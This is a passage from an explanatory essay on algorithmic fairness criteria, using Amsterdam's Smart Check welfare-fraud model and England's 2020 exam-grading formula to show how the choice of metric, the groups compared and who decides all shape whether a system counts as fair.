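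Until it has done so, it can trust only one of the four group criteria, statistical parity. Bargh points out that this criterion does not require verified outcomes, whereas error-rate parity does. The model flags 60% of A and 30% of B regardless of what the inspectors recorded. But statistical parity is not necessarily the right criterion just because it is easy to measure. Even without the slips, 40% of A's claims and 30% of B's are incorrect, and flagging both groups at the same rate would not reflect that difference.

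### Why do the remaining base rates differ?

Weerts stresses that nobody can tell from a data set alone whether a gap reflects faulty measurement or existing inequality. One cause she describes is that Dutch agencies often rely on data from other organisations, such as landlords and childcare providers. A housing association can supply tidy records, but a private landlord with two flats may not, so his tenants may face more checks.

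If this explains part of the gap between A and B, the city can use *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal selection rates among people who share some explanatory factor. In Weerts's invented hiring example, an employer selects 60% of men and 33% of women. Among applicants with little experience, the rates are 40% and 30%, and among those with a lot of experience, both are 80%. Experience accounts for most of the gap, and the rest is among the less experienced applicants.

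This method can also make an unfair disparity seem justified. If claimants in group A rent from small landlords because housing associations used to turn them away, comparing them only with other tenants of small landlords conceals that injustice. Binns's approach of matching the measure to the assumed cause applies here, but the city may do better to act on the cause itself. For example, if claimants make mistakes because the form is confusing, a clearer form would reduce the number of incorrect claims, which changing the threshold cannot do.

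### What does an error cost, and what can the model not see?

In Amsterdam, investigators can request bank statements, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, while the applicant waits for money. A city that takes this harm seriously has reason to equalise false positive rates. After the correction, it would have to flag about 64 correct claims in group A, instead of 300, to match group B's rate of 10.7%. It could do this by raising the threshold for A, but it would then miss more of A's incorrect claims.

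Those misses can hurt claimants too. Someone who receives too much money for a year may have to pay it all back, and Amsterdam said it built its model partly to prevent such debts. The city can reduce this conflict by changing what follows an error. If its first response to a flag were a phone call instead of a home visit, a wrong flag would do less harm. If it waived repayment when its staff had missed an honest mistake, a miss would cost the city money but not put the claimant in debt.

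Some relevant facts will be missing whichever errors the city decides to equalise. If many people in group A have irregular working hours, their incomes will fluctuate, and the model may wrongly treat the fluctuations as a sign of concealment. Comparing error rates could reveal this pattern, but not that a particular claimant reported late because he was caring for a dying parent. He needs a chance to explain before the investigation starts.

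### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced most of these questions when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applicants to investigate. The city began work in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer applicants, find a larger share of real problems and avoid bias. The Netherlands had a painful history with welfare algorithms. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

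The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the confidential data. According to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

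The city chose *false positive share* as its fairness definition. This is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong, because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on efficiency. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends this kind of reasoning to developers. It says that the meaning of fairness always depends on context, and advises them to identify who might suffer what harm before they choose a metric.

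The reason was good, but false positive share was an odd way to express it, because it divides by the whole group, including people whose applications do need investigation. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applications in one group are correct, and 900 of the 1,000 in another. If the model wrongly flags 100 people in each, the false positive shares are equal. Yet everyone with a correct application in the first group faces an investigation, compared with one in nine in the second. The ordinary false positive rate would have shown this difference because it divides only by the number of people with correct applications.

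The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city had checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

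To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to those without the label, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases have the label. If each labelled non-Western case counts as 0.875 of a case and each unlabelled one as about 1.19, the weighted share with the label is 52.5%. Weights of about 1.17 for labelled Western cases and 0.86 for unlabelled ones give the same share. A model trained with these weights is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with the label. The method removes the gap between the groups in the old labels, whether it came from biased caseworkers or from real differences.

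In the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected from the impossibility results when base rates differ. The city had not looked at parenthood, and reweighting also made the model worse for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

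In a live pilot in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. Its bias had reversed, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal.

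The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, stating that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to decide between because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the bias analysis. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 22% difference would amount to about 18 people, which could easily be due to chance.

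The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had objected long before there were any pilot results. It heard the plans in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and lacked democratic control, that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also called for an end to the project. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

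In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The city knew only from the statistics that the correction had failed to carry over to live cases. But the statistics could not resolve the Participation Council's main objection, which would have stood even if every group had had the same false positive share. Stopping the model did not remove the unfairness either, because applications went back to caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision.

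### England's exam grades in 2020

Amsterdam could at least investigate applications and count its errors. In England in 2020 the target outcome never occurred, because the government had cancelled the summer exams during the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to submit the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers' grades turned out to be much more generous than past results, so Ofqual relied mainly on the rankings and a formula. Its interim report of August 2020 on that summer's grades sets out the method. For each subject in each school, the predicted share of students with a given grade was

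P = C + r(q − p)

where C is the share who had achieved that grade at the school in recent years. The term q is the share one would expect from this year's students given their earlier exam results, p is the same expectation for the school's previous students, and r is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students used to get an A. Based on earlier results, 20% of this year's class would be expected to get an A, compared with 15% of previous classes, and r is 1. The formula then gives 10% + (20% − 15%) = 15%. In a class of 20, the top three students in the teacher's ranking get an A. Leaving aside a later adjustment to national standards, the fourth gets a lower grade, however well she might have done in the exam.

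The formula did not work for small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for classes of up to five students and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, so private school students benefited more often from generous grading by teachers. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, compared with 2 points in comprehensives.

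Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other characteristics. It found gaps similar to those of earlier years and concluded there was no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias. This test compared outcomes, which makes it closer to statistical parity than to error-rate parity, and it used previous years as the standard. A formula that carries forward each school's past results can be expected to pass such a test. Passing is little evidence that the earlier gaps were fair, and no evidence that a particular student got the grade she would have earned.

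When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1% of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments, most of them by one grade. About 2% were higher. Students protested, and many objected that the formula had judged them by the performance of earlier students at their school. On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

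The complaint was about the treatment of individuals, so it could not be answered with group averages. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results was not responsible for those results and could not overcome them. A teacher might have known how good she was, but that knowledge entered the formula only as her place in a ranking, which she could not challenge. This was made worse because universities used the grades to decide whom to admit, while Ofqual was trying to keep standards stable across the country.

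The remedy, which replaced a national formula with teachers' individual judgement, also made grades somewhat less consistent. Teachers differ in generosity, so two equally good students at different schools could still get different grades. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third, which made 2020 results hard to compare with those of other years.

### Picking the metric one passes

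If the right fairness criterion depends on the context, an organisation can describe the context in a way that favours a criterion its product meets. Lighthouse Reports' figures for one version of the Amsterdam model show how much freedom this gives an organisation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
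| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

A vendor who wanted to deny bias against migrants could publish only the last row and defend that choice with a reasonable argument about what a flag means. Hinsch proposes a single fixed test to prevent such "fairness shopping", but he prefers equality of predictive values, which is what the last row measures.

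Testers have just as much freedom in choosing which groups to compare. Amsterdam reported on nationality, where its correction had worked in the test data, but did not examine parents, for whom the correction had made matters worse. The timing of a test matters too. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, still says that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim dates from before the pilot, and although the entry marks the model as out of use, it does not mention that the bias reversed.

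An organisation can limit its own freedom by publishing the criterion, the groups, the largest gap it will tolerate and its reasons before it sees any results. Afterwards it can publish the four counts for each group (true and false positives, true and false negatives), so that anyone can calculate all the other measures. Weerts notes that researchers often summarise the differences in a single score, such as the largest gap between any two groups, and that such scores are hard to interpret. The 14 data professionals she interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector all looked at selection rates and, where possible, at errors.

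Discrimination law also constrains the choice, because a court can reject the organisation's reasons. Under Dutch law, an apparently neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it. The practice must pursue a legitimate aim by suitable means, its harm must be proportionate to that aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Weerts concludes that metrics can never replace this assessment. For example, a city whose system has equal error rates across groups could still lose in court if it made home visits to claimants when a letter would have worked as well.

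### Who has the right to choose?

The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism observes that organisations often treat profiling as a technical choice, although it can have major social consequences. Amsterdam's city councillors learned about Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and do not fit in a checkbox.

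The Participation Council influenced which variables the model used. But it could only advise, so it could not get an answer to its more basic question of whether the city should use the model at all. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. According to the city's decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, and the city would consult organisations representing claimants until it had designed a new one. The stated reason was unrelated to Smart Check, but the main body that had objected on claimants' behalf no longer existed when the city council took its final vote that April.

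One possible way to choose a definition is to ask the public, whose preferences seem to vary with the setting. Earlier studies found that laypeople favoured equal false positive rates for bail, and equal false positive and false negative rates for predicting child maltreatment. For loans, they preferred decisions that took account of each applicant's repayment rate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reviews these findings and then examines a more divisive question, whether an algorithm may deliberately favour groups that have suffered discrimination.

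Two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, had 1,193 participants in total. Each participant read about an algorithm that recommended people for interviews or for release. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the algorithm favoured members of historically marginalised groups over others with similar records, that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it treated everyone equally regardless of group. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. The descriptions did not say which groups were marginalised, so participants had to decide that for themselves.

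People of all political leanings and identities approved of equal treatment and condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the one that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinion split by race. Participants from racial minorities rated it as highly as equal treatment, while those from the dominant racial group rated it as badly as the algorithm that favoured the privileged.

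Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had faced, and still faced, discrimination in hiring or bail, and this made no difference to their view of the algorithm. But two paragraphs that name no group are a weak test of whether evidence could resolve the disagreement. A city might do better if it could show its residents how its inspectors had treated group A.

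The experiments also leave much of the choice open, because "equal treatment" meant only that the algorithm ignored group membership. A model can do that and still violate every group criterion, so someone who approves of equal treatment has not chosen between predictive parity and error-rate parity. In the benefits example, a higher threshold for group A would equalise false positive rates, but many people would see it as favouritism. They might accept deleting 200 trivial slips from A's records, which also helps group A, because the deletion corrects a mistake.

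A majority vote would not be enough to make the choice legitimate, because most residents would not have to open their homes to an investigator. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam, a small part of the population, were on welfare at the end of 2024. An elected council can weigh the cost of fraud against other uses of public money, and it answers to voters for the result. But claimants also need some power of their own, such as a right for their representatives to see the test results and to require a council vote before a pilot begins.
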